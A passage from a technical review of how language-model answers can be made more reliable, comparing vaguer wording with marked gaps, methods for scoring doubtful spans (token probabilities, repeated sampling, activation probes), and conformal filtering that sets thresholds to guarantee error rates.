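Measuring a claim's information only partly solves this problem, because a claim can be informative without answering the reader's question. About 700 people won a Nobel Prize in the 20th century, and six won one in 1901. By Goren and colleagues' formula, "won the Nobel Prize in 1901" scores about 0.89 and "won the Nobel Prize in the 20th century" about 0.60, so the vaguer claim appears to keep two-thirds of the information. But the fact that the person won a Nobel Prize at all scores about 0.58 on its own, so a reader who asked when they won learns almost nothing from the vaguer claim.

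Ellinger and Groh score a date by the length of the period it covers, so an exact day gets 1, a year 0.54 and a century 0.18. This avoids the double counting, but a year is often all a reader wants, and it may be useless on a form that asks for a full date of birth. Specificity is hard to measure even without considering what the reader needs. *Granuscore* (2026) estimates it for any text without a reference answer, but Ellinger and Groh found that word count agreed better than Granuscore with human judgments of which of two answers was more specific.

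The usefulness of a vaguer statement can be put into the scoring rule for guesses. If it is worth v to the reader when right, has probability p of being right and loses L points when wrong, it beats an omission when

p × v > (1 − p) × L

Suppose "in the early 1900s" is 95% likely to be right and an error loses 3 points. Giving this vaguer date is then better than leaving the date out if it is worth more than about 16% as much as an exact date. It is worth well over that in a short biography, but less than that on the form.

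Models still need the option of giving no answer. Ellinger and Groh removed the training examples that taught their smallest model to reply "I don't know". Its accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 79%, but its overall score, which subtracts a point for each error, fell from 8.3 to 1.4 per 100 questions. Training a model to be vaguer can also make it less likely to abstain. On a kind of question not used in training, the original Gemma model's response was better than the retrained one's in 1,103 cases. In 916 of those, the retrained model gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained.

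### What a vaguer sentence hides

A vaguer sentence hides the model's doubt, and Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy. A system that often gets dates wrong can produce the same smooth paragraph as one that rarely mentions them.

Leaving a detail out without marking the gap can do more damage than stating it less precisely. In one of Goren and colleagues' examples, the original answer said that the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral fundraising campaign for the nerve disease ALS, raised $115 million in eight weeks and a further $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90%, the edited answer keeps the $2.8 million and drops the $115 million, so a reader would conclude that the campaign raised about a fortieth of the sum the model first gave. Writing "[main total left out, amount uncertain]" would have prevented this, and so would "more than $100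 million", if the model was confident of that.

Goren and colleagues also tested whether the edited answers were more useful than the originals. Three runs of a GPT-5.6 model compared 100 unlabeled pairs. The majority chose the edited answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models that wrote the answers, the majority chose the original 12 times and the edited version 3 times. Often the two were about equally correct and the original had more detail. As models make fewer errors, making their answers vaguer corrects fewer mistakes but removes just as much detail, although the same is true of leaving gaps. The test included no answers with marked gaps, so it doesn't show whether readers would find those more useful than vaguer answers.

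### Choosing one or using both

A vaguer statement is better when the detail has a natural larger unit, the model is confident at that level, and the reader can use the result. For example, a biography that mentions Curie's prize in passing loses little by giving the decade instead of the year, and a description of a city loses little by giving its population as "about two million".

A gap is better when only an exact value is useful, as with the dose, the function argument and the citation, or when the only version safe to state is something everyone already knows. It is also better when another program will read the answer. An empty date field can trigger a search, whereas "early 1900s" may cause an error or, worse, be stored in the database as 1900.

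Often the model can both give a less precise detail and mark the gap, as in "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in the early 1900s [exact year not known]". The reader gets the rough date and learns that the model couldn't supply the exact one. For high-stakes uses, Goren and colleagues recommend being open about where a system has made an answer vaguer. Their method already records which claims it changed, so adding the marks would take little extra work. But the biographies in their test averaged about 50 claims each, and a bracket after every softened claim would make them tiring to read, so it makes sense to mark only the details that the user asked for or is likely to act on.

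## Finding the doubtful span

A system that leaves gaps has to estimate how likely each part of an answer is to be right, such as 98% for "Polish" and 55% for the year, because the model doesn't print these numbers. It then has to decide which words to cut. Most systems split the answer into claims or spans, give each one a doubt score, and find the words that correspond to the high-scoring ones. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gave the words, repeated answers to the same question, asking the model how sure it is, or its internal activations.

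Researchers usually compare these methods by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong claim gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a method can do well on it and still be badly calibrated.

### Word probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest doubt score for a claim multiplies the probabilities of its words:

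doubt = 1 − P(word 1) × P(word 2) × … × P(word n)

Another common score is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next words. Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the model already produces the probabilities.

But a low probability can have several causes. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes doubt about wording ("physicist" or "scientist"), doubt about what to mention next (the year of the prize or the field), and doubt about the fact itself (1901 or 1903). Only doubt about the fact is a reason to leave a gap. The table uses invented probabilities to show all three kinds of doubt in the Curie sentence.

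| Text so far | Possible next word | Probability | Relation to the word the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| …was a Polish | physicist | 48% | Same |
| | scientist | 40% | Neutral |
| | chemist | 4% | Contradicts |
| | others | 8% | Neutral |
| …won the Nobel Prize in | 1901 | 33% | Same |
| | physics | 30% | Neutral |
| | 1903 | 27% | Contradicts |
| | others | 10% | Neutral |

On raw probability, "physicist" gets 48% and "1901" gets 33%, so a threshold of 50% would remove both. Fadeeva and colleagues' method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to count only the doubt about the fact. It takes the ten likeliest alternatives to each word and puts each one into the claim. A small entailment model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares the result with the original. The score for the word is then

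P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradicts))

The calculation excludes neutral alternatives, so "physicist" now gets 48/52, or 92%, and "1901" gets 33/60, or 55%. A threshold of 70% would therefore remove only the year. Function words such as "the" automatically get 100%, and the doubt score for a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores. One weakness of the method is that an entailment model may well classify "physicist" and "chemist" as contradictory, which would lower the score of a correct claim, since Curie was both.

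Fadeeva and colleagues report AUCs of 0.58 to 0.71 on English biographies written by four models, 0.04 to 0.07 above the best rival method for each model. The lowest score was for GPT-3.5, where OpenAI's interface gave only five alternatives per token. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on 4,873 short answers from four small open models in four languages. Its AUC was 0.77, against 0.73 to 0.75 for simpler scores. At a threshold that wrongly marked 10% of the correct claims, the method found 48% of the wrong ones.

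Fadeeva and colleagues measured 8% extra running time, not counting the time spent splitting the text into claims, while Dentan and colleagues measured 124%. The hardware and answer lengths differed, which presumably explains some of the gap.

A newer method works without the entailment model. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, count how often tokens appear next to each other in Wikipedia. Tokens that share their most common neighbours, such as "699" and "499" in prices, can usually replace each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. It then uses the language model's probabilities to compute a type of entropy that is high only when the probability is spread over contradictory alternatives. The score should therefore be high when the model is split between the years 1901 and 1903, and low when it is split between "an" and "the".

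This method takes 5.6% of the time needed to write the answer and runs on an ordinary processor, while comparable versions of claim-conditioned probability took 46% on a graphics processor. On 698 hand-labelled answers from 16 models, claim-conditioned probability had a slightly better AUC overall. But among the claims with the highest doubt scores, up to the point where each method had found a fifth of the errors, an average of 78% were wrong with the new method and 69% with claim-conditioned probability. The difference matters because each false alarm replaces a correct claim with a gap.

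### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask the same question again. If the model gives a different year each time, the year is doubtful. In its basic form, the confidence in a claim is the average support it gets from m new answers:

confidence = (support from answer 1 + … + support from answer m) / m

Suppose that out of ten new answers about Curie, three give 1901, two give 1903 and five mention no year. The confidence in 1901 is 3/10, or 30%, if the five answers without a year count as a lack of support, and 3/5, or 60%, if they are ignored.

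*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of both rules on 500 biography prompts and 400 questions on science and geography, using five models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Counting an omission against a claim worked better for every model on both sets of prompts. Perhaps models mention a detail less consistently when they have learned it only weakly.

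The best sampling methods had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.80 on the biographies. Bouchard and colleagues varied the number of new answers for some methods and found almost no benefit beyond five. Even so, writing five extra answers takes several times as much computation as writing one. Johnson and colleagues' system for marking doubtful code also relies on sampled alternatives.

Sampling removes many errors but also a lot of correct content. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims with the least support, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 wrong ones and 27 correct ones. Most of the scores were also poorly calibrated.

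Another approach turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses this approach to extend methods designed for short answers to long answers. With one question per claim, the AUC was only 0.62 to 0.65 in Bouchard and colleagues' biography test. Many claims don't lead to questions with a single right answer. A model that knows about both of Curie's prizes might answer "When did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize?" with 1903 one time and 1911 the next, and so appear unsure of both.

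Asking the model how confident it is in each claim takes less computation. A system can request a number, or it can ask whether the claim is true and read off the probability of the word "True". Bouchard and colleagues found that stated numbers ranked claims less well than direct agreement across answers, but better than the question method. The true-or-false version can fail almost completely. In *SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, favoured "True" for 93.8% of claims, and the AUC was 0.53.

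### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, train a probe to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. For each token it computes

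p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's activations near the end of the network, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens. If a model writes "1901" as the tokens "190" and "1", and these score 0.3 and 0.8, the date scores 0.8.

Obeso and colleagues got training labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each detail and label it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the process found 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as wrong. These labeling errors add some noise to both the training and the test scores.

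Labelling is expensive, but the finished probe adds almost no running time and can score tokens as the model writes them. A stronger version also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. These weights can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training keeps the change small. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Semantic entropy, the sampling method in the table, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across those groups.

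| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These are large improvements, but the probes still make many mistakes. On the long factual answers, the stronger probe found 72% of the wrong details at a threshold that also marked 10% of the correct ones. If 20 of an answer's 100 details are wrong, the probe would create about 14 justified gaps and 8 unjustified ones, and the error rate among the remaining details would fall from 20% to about 8%. If only 5 are wrong, it would create about 4 justified gaps and 9 or 10 unjustified ones. The same detector therefore removes more correct details as models become more accurate, unless the designer raises the threshold and accepts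 more missed errors.

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually share. But a probe on one model can check text written by another, which means running a second model over the text. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, checking another model's text typically lowered the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.04.

*SpanUQ* also predicts the spans themselves. Its probe reads the activations of a finished answer and outputs up to 32 spans, each with a start, an end and a doubt score. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the sentence about Curie winning in 1901, "Polish physicist" gets a doubt score of 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81.

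The probe learns from disagreement between samples instead of from checked facts. For each training question, the model writes one main answer and 20 samples. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into claims and judges whether each sample supports, contradicts or doesn't mention them. The label for a claim is

doubt = contradicting samples / (supporting samples + contradicting samples)

If three answers gave 1901, two gave 1903 and five gave no year, the label would be 2/5, or 0.4. After training, the probe estimates this number from a single answer and adds less than 3% to the running time.

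On five models, SpanUQ had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for a simpler probe and 0.78 to 0.82 for a sampling method. But the AUCs measure how well each method predicts disagreement between samples, which is what SpanUQ was trained to do. The sampling method also had to give every span in an answer the same score. SpanUQ's five headline AUCs are all higher than the averages Zhang and colleagues got when they repeated the training with different random seeds, most clearly for Mistral 7B (0.91 against an average of 0.88).

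A test against human judgment is more informative. Five annotators checked 2,000 of Qwen3-14B's spans against outside sources and judged 18.6% to be wrong. The table shows how many errors remain after each method removes the spans it scores as most doubtful.

| Method | Errors when keeping 80% | When keeping 60% | When keeping 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Simpler probe, given the correct boundaries | 12.8% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
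| Token entropy | 15.2% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Agreement across samples, one score per answer | 16.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Stated confidence, one score per answer | 16.4% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

When SpanUQ removes a fifth of the spans, about half of the removed spans are wrong. Removing another two-fifths lowers the error rate by only about four percentage points, so most of the extra gaps replace correct content.

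Probes look like the best choice for anyone who can train one. But Obeso and colleagues' test and Zhang and colleagues' test used different models and labels, so their scores don't show which probe is better. Both tests also used models well behind today's best.

### Where the gap should start and end

Even a perfect doubt score for a claim doesn't show which words to cut. The claim that Curie won in 1901, for example, involves almost the whole sentence. Fadeeva and colleagues leave a word unmarked if it belongs to both a reliable claim and an unreliable one. Since the claim that Curie won a Nobel Prize is reliable, "won the Nobel Prize" stays unmarked and only "in 1901" is marked. However, the rule needs a match between each claim and the original words, and for one model about 5% of claims had no match.

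A cut that is too short can reveal the guess. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", perhaps only the "02" is wrong, and a probe may give its highest score to just that token. Cutting it leaves "born in 20", which is broken and still reveals the century. Dentan and colleagues discuss a wrong price of $1,699, which a model writes as the tokens "$", "1", "," and "699", and note that any decision about which of these are wrong would be arbitrary. If a system cuts only "699", the reader can still tell that the guess was between $1,000 and $1,999. Other parts of the text can also reveal a guess. If the answer still says that Curie won "at the age of 34", anyone who knows she was born in 1867 can work out the missing 1901.

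Cutting too much removes correct content. Starting the gap at "who won" loses the prize as well as the year, and cutting the whole sentence loses everything. In Bouchard and colleagues' biographies, 72% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were correct but only 46% of its sentences were, so even a perfect sentence-level detector would have to delete more than half of the sentences.

The *MUCH* benchmark uses a simple rule that splits text at punctuation and at common words such as "in" and "was". This takes only 0.2% of the time needed to write the answer. In the Curie sentence, "in 1901" becomes one piece, and replacing it leaves a natural sentence: "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize [year not known]." But the rule also puts "was a Polish physicist" into one piece, so marking her nationality as doubtful would remove her profession too.

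Some errors have no natural boundary. In "Becquerel discovered polonium and the Curies discovered radioactivity", every name is real and both discoveries happened, but they are credited to the wrong people. Obeso and colleagues' probe is designed mainly to detect invented details, not this kind of error. Even if a system detected the error, the only clean gap would cover both discoveries.

To score predicted boundaries, researchers usually compare them with human marks. Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest on finding false spans in 14 languages, did this character by character. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in the contest, a character counted as false in the main reference if more than half of the annotators had marked it. The score, called intersection over union, is

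characters in both spans / characters in either span

If the annotators mark "1901", some possible predictions score as follows.

| Predicted span | Score | What remains after cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 1.00 | …who won the Nobel Prize in [gap] |
| in 1901 | 0.57 | …who won the Nobel Prize [gap] |
| 01 | 0.50 | …who won the Nobel Prize in 19[gap] |
| won the Nobel Prize in 1901 | 0.15 | …who [gap] |

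The spans "In 1901" and "01" score about the same, although only the first makes a usable gap. The measure was designed for highlighting errors, where missing a character or two does little harm.

People don't agree closely on span boundaries either. *Mycelium* (2026) compares each Mu-SHROOM annotator with the rest. In 376 cases, one person's marks fell entirely inside the text the others had marked between them, and both had the same number of spans. They seemed to agree on where the errors were, but the average overlap was 0.50, and the score for exact matches was 0.03.

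Annotators agree much better when the pieces they judge are fixed in advance. Two annotators who judged whether claims collected for *MUCH* were correct had a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. After Dentan and colleagues filtered out ambiguous answers, kappa on the remaining claims was 0.92. Kappa and overlap aren't directly comparable, but these results suggest that annotators find it harder to agree on where an error starts and ends than on whether there is one.

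A detector can also score doubt roughly right but misplace the boundaries of the doubtful span. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest entry whose doubt scores correlated at 0.42 with the annotators' scores, though its predicted spans had an overlap of only 0.03.

SpanUQ does far better by its own measure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of predicted spans that match a reference span with the share of reference spans it finds, is 0.91, against 0.65 for the best simple rule. But a language model produced the reference spans, and an overlap of 0.3 counts as a match, so "01" would be a successful prediction for "1901". The result is good evidence that SpanUQ finds the right area, but not that its boundaries are good places to cut. A safer design would use the detector to find the area and then extend the cut to a whole name, number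 or phrase.

### Long answers and unfamiliar subjects

Most methods get worse as answers get longer. When Fadeeva and colleagues scored only the first two sentences of each biography, then the first five, then all of them, the AUC of every method fell. They suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text than one trained on long answers. Short answers take much less work to label, but a probe trained only on them is less accurate on the long texts where gaps would be most useful.

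SpanUQ also has a fixed limit of 32 spans, which is enough for most answers in its own test, where the average was about 15 spans. But Goren and colleagues' biographies averaged about 50 claims, so SpanUQ would have to process them in parts or use a larger limit.

An unfamiliar subject can increase the number of doubtful claims without making them much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues grouped people by how often readers visit their Wikipedia pages. Their detector's AUC was 0.95 for the most popular group and 0.94 for the least popular. But in the training data, the average doubt label was 0.16 for the popular group and 0.48 for the obscure one, so a biography of an obscure person would have many more gaps. These AUCs again measure how well the detector predicts disagreement between samples, not factual errors.

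A change of subject had a larger effect on sampling. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the best AUC for each model ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies, but from 0.67 to 0.72 on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The AUCs for Obeso and colleagues' probes held steady on medical questions, which weren't in the probes' training data, while the AUC for token entropy fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

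### Errors the model makes confidently

Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. Gemma gave the same wrong birth year for Harold Urey in all 20 samples, so sampling would have assigned it full confidence. Token probabilities and stated confidence have the same weakness if the model has learned the wrong fact well.

Zhang and colleagues' human labels show how common such errors can be. Of the 2,000 spans that the annotators checked, 1,562 had a doubt label below 0.2, meaning that few or none of the samples contradicted them. The annotators judged 5.8% of these to be wrong, which is about 91 errors, or roughly a quarter of all the errors in the set. A system that removed the other 438 spans would be justified in about 282 cases, but would leave those 91 errors in the text. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also remove much correct content.

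Probes might do better, depending on their labels. A probe trained on disagreement between samples learns to treat a consistently repeated error as reliable. Obeso and colleagues' labels come from web searches, so their probe can learn from confident errors if the activations for those errors differ from those for correct facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that activations may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in the sampled text. But the main scores in both papers combine confident and hesitant errors, so they don't show how many of the confident ones a probe would catch.

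Checking claims against an outside source, such as a web search or a database, is more dependable but slow, since one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches. Zhang and colleagues propose checking only the spans with high doubt scores to save effort. This would help avoid unnecessary gaps, because a search could confirm a correct claim that had a high doubt score, but it would miss every error with a low score. A system that can run only a few searches should therefore use some of them on claims with low doubt scores, starting with those that would do the most harm if they were wrong, such as the dose for the sick dog.

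## Guaranteeing an error rate for what remains

If the confidence scores are too high, fewer than 90% of the claims that pass a 90% threshold may be correct. Conformal filtering uses labelled examples to set the threshold, so that a chosen error rate holds on average even when the scores are badly calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) developed it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* from conformal prediction, a general statistical technique for attaching error rates to a model's outputs.

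### How the filter sets its threshold

The method has six steps:

1. Collect questions like the ones the system will face, let the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto counted how many of five new answers from GPT-4 contained it.
3. Label every claim as true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto did this by hand, using Google, and counted unverifiable claims as false.
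4. For each answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so this is the score of the answer's most confident false claim. An answer with no false claims gets a threshold of 0.
5. Sort these thresholds from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of answers and α is the target error rate.
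6. In every new answer, remove the claims that don't score above that threshold.

In the Curie sentence, the three true claims score 98% or 99% and the false year scores 55%, so the sentence gets a threshold of 55%. Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and the target error rate is 10%. The cutoff is then the 18th smallest threshold, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest thresholds are 84%, 90% and 97%, the 18th smallest is 90%, and the filter keeps only claims that score above 90%.

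This works because a new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, though it is unknown until someone checks the claims. If the new answer is like the other 19, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the threshold the filter uses, so the filter removes every false claim. The chance of an error-free result is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%.

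The guarantee does not require accurate scores. It would hold even with random ones, but the filter would have to delete far more claims. A single false claim with a high score gives its whole answer a high threshold, and a few such answers raise the threshold for all answers.

The number of labelled examples also limits how low the target can go. With 19 answers, a 5% target requires the largest of the 19 thresholds. A 1% target would require a 20th, which doesn't exist, so the filter would have to delete everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 labelled answers.

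On GPT-4's biographies, the filter raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On questions people typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, the gain was similar, but the filter removed only about a tenth of the claims.

### What the guarantee covers

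A 10% target means that at most 10% of filtered answers contain a false claim, not that one delivered claim in ten is wrong. An answer with one false claim out of 20 fails the conformal test, just as an answer with 20 false claims does. Other methods control the share of false claims instead. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, limits the average share of false claims in the filtered response. That may be enough for a biography, but a reader who follows every step of a set of instructions needs the whole answer to be right.

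The guarantee is also an average over similar questions, so it doesn't apply to any particular answer. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, a filter could leave errors in none of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones and still meet a 10% target. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, 2026) found this pattern in a related method for step-by-step solutions. The overall error rate stayed near the target, but the longest solutions and the harder problems tended to have more errors. A biography of Marie Curie and one of an obscure politician could therefore have the same 90% guarantee but differ greatly in reliability.

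The average is also taken over possible sets of labelled examples. With 19 examples drawn at random and a target of 90%, there is about a 1 in 12 chance that the resulting filter will produce error-free answers less than 80% of the time. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples per dataset in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The measured success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. More examples reduce this variation.

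The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the labelled examples and the new question could swap places without changing any of the probabilities. This holds when both are drawn at random from the same stream of questions, but a new subject, a new prompt or an updated model can break it. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a change of model by setting thresholds with Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims and applying them to text from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with a large drop on maths problems. A company that replaces its model should therefore label new examples before it repeats the old guarantee.

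In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought the filter back to its target but left many more answers empty. The filter still missed its target when the labelled examples contained too few false claims, so the correction requires knowing roughly how many to expect.

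### When one claim depends on another

Ordinary conformal filtering judges claims separately, which can ruin an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that it isn't a fraction of whole numbers. The proof might begin like this:

1. Suppose that √2 is a fraction.
2. Write it as p/q in lowest terms.
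3. Squaring gives p² = 2q².
4. So p² is even.

If the filter deletes step 3, step 4 has no support. Step 4 is also neither true nor false by itself, because p is only a name for a number that the proof introduced.

A filter that judges each step separately can also delete a wrong step but keep a wrong answer that depends on it. In a school problem from Cheung and colleagues, someone with 90 trading cards, 40 of them water cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model leaves out the 8 lost cards when it calculates the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, and concludes that 31% of the cards are water cards instead of 33%. The filter would delete the wrong total, whose risk score of 0.473 is above the threshold of 0.156, but keep the final answer, which scores 0.000.

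Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address this with a stricter standard. An answer is coherently factual if every claim in it follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. To apply the standard, they have GPT-4o draw a deducibility graph, with a point for each claim and an arrow from each claim to the ones that depend on it. In the proof above, the arrows run from step 1 to 2 to 3 to 4.

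For each possible threshold, the method removes the doubtful claims and then every claim that depends on one already removed. If step 3 is removed, so is step 4. Human annotators label the remaining versions, and the method picks a threshold with the same ranking rule as before. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried setting the threshold with the ordinary filter first and removing the unsupported steps afterwards. The results were coherent, but the filter often overshot its target and so deleted more than necessary.

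On competition maths problems, the graph method kept close to 80% of the claims at a 10% target error rate and nearly 90% at a 15% target. But an error-free output can still leave out the final answer. At the 10% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary filtering.

Keeping the argument intact most clearly helped when Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered solutions back to the model and asked it to fill in the blanks. Before filtering, 28% of the model's answers were wrong.

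| Target error rate for the filter | Wrong after refilling, graph method | Wrong after refilling, ordinary filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 11% | 17% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% |

At the strictest target, ordinary filtering hardly helped, perhaps because it left fragments that were hard to build on.

The method needs a good graph, and GPT-4o had trouble producing one for long solutions. The graphs for biographies were nonsensical and sometimes circular, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest code as a more natural use, since a program's parts depend on each other in known ways.

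Cheung and colleagues' method, CROP, keeps the steps of a solution until one has a risk score above the threshold, then withholds the rest. In the card problem, it keeps the original total of 90 and the 32 remaining water cards, and another model then completes the solution correctly. Because CROP doesn't use the graph, it also withholds later steps that don't depend on the doubtful one.

In tests with a 5% target, CROP kept 97% of the steps on one set of maths problems and 82% on another, slightly more than the 96% and 78% kept by a method that had to keep or withhold each solution whole. CROP kept fewer steps with some detectors that had a higher AUC, because it stops at the first step above the threshold, however well the detector ranks the rest.

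A second model reached more correct final answers when it started from CROP's partial solutions than with the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and problem set. When the original solution contained an error, the second model did about 6 percentage points better than when it started from the question alone if CROP stopped at or before the first error, but 20 points worse if an error remained in the kept part.

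### Choosing a reliable answer instead of pruning one

Since a model can write many answers to the same question, a system can look for one that needs no cuts. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) sample complete answers and multiply the confidence scores of the claims in each. Their system discards any answer whose product is below a threshold and picks at random from the rest. Abstaining always remains an option.

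In the experiments, the model wrote 20 answers per question. Each answer had a weight of 4.5%, and abstention had a weight of 10%. If all 20 answers pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If only five pass, their combined weight is 22.5%, so it abstains about 31% of the time (10/32.5). If none pass, it always abstains. Labelled examples set the threshold, as in conformal filtering, but the calculation is harder because changing the threshold also changes which answers the system is likely to choose. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses from a fixed number of samples in this way.

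Emmenegger and colleagues compared the method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B. On maths problems, the filter very often produced incomplete answers once the target for error-free answers reached 60%. The new method did so less often, and when it did not abstain, its answers were more likely to be complete as the target rose. This suits maths, where a partial solution may be worth little.

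Biographies gave a different result. When GPT-5.4 rated all the outputs, including the abstentions, it preferred the heavily edited biographies to a mixture of full biographies and refusals. The biographies that the new method did deliver were also slightly more likely to contain an error. A language model's preferences may not match readers', but the result fits the basic case for partial answers, since facts about a person are often useful on their own.

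Choosing among complete answers can also create silent omissions. The Curie sentence with the doubtful year has a product of 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.55, or about 0.53. A version that never mentions the year has a product of 0.96. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept only the second version, which has no marked gap because it never contained the year.

### Empty answers count as error-free

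Conformal filtering counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto point out that the threshold may be high enough to remove every claim from an answer. A system could meet any target success rate by always returning nothing, so the success rate is a poor measure of how useful the filter is.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose four additional measures and apply them to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question.

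| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Non-empty rate | Answers that keep at least one claim |
| Non-vacuous factuality | Non-empty answers that contain no false claim |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information to settle the question |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, but only for questions where the unfiltered answer had enough |

If someone asks when Curie won her prize and the filter returns "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize", the answer passes the first two measures but fails the third. The fourth shows whether the filter caused the failure. It did if the draft gave the correct year and the filter removed it, but not if the draft gave a wrong year, such as 1901, because the answer was then insufficient before filtering.

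Chen and colleagues found that every scoring method they tried kept few correct claims at strict error-rate targets. Larger models didn't reliably score claims better than smaller ones. A small program that checks whether the documents support each claim did as well as the language models on biographies, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much content answers lose under stricter targets. In multi-hop retrieval, the results of one search shape the next. Rehman and Yeh also ran a simpler reference test with a single search, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several documents. The targets in the table are for the share of answers with no unsupported claims.

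| Target | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support | Kept claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| 85% | 72% | 53% | 83% | 91% |
| 90% | 61% | 41% | 85% | 91% |
| 95% | 21% | 11% | 89% | 87% |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% removed most of the remaining claims, but the ones kept were no more likely to be supported. The result was similar when the same model answered the same questions with multi-hop retrieval, where non-empty answers fell from 89% to 22% and kept claims from 68% to 8%.

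The most misleading success rate was GPT-4o-mini's on Google search questions. At the 95% target, 96% of its filtered answers counted as fully supported, but 90% were empty. Only 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, compared with 70% at the 80% target, so almost all of the apparent improvement came from returning empty answers.

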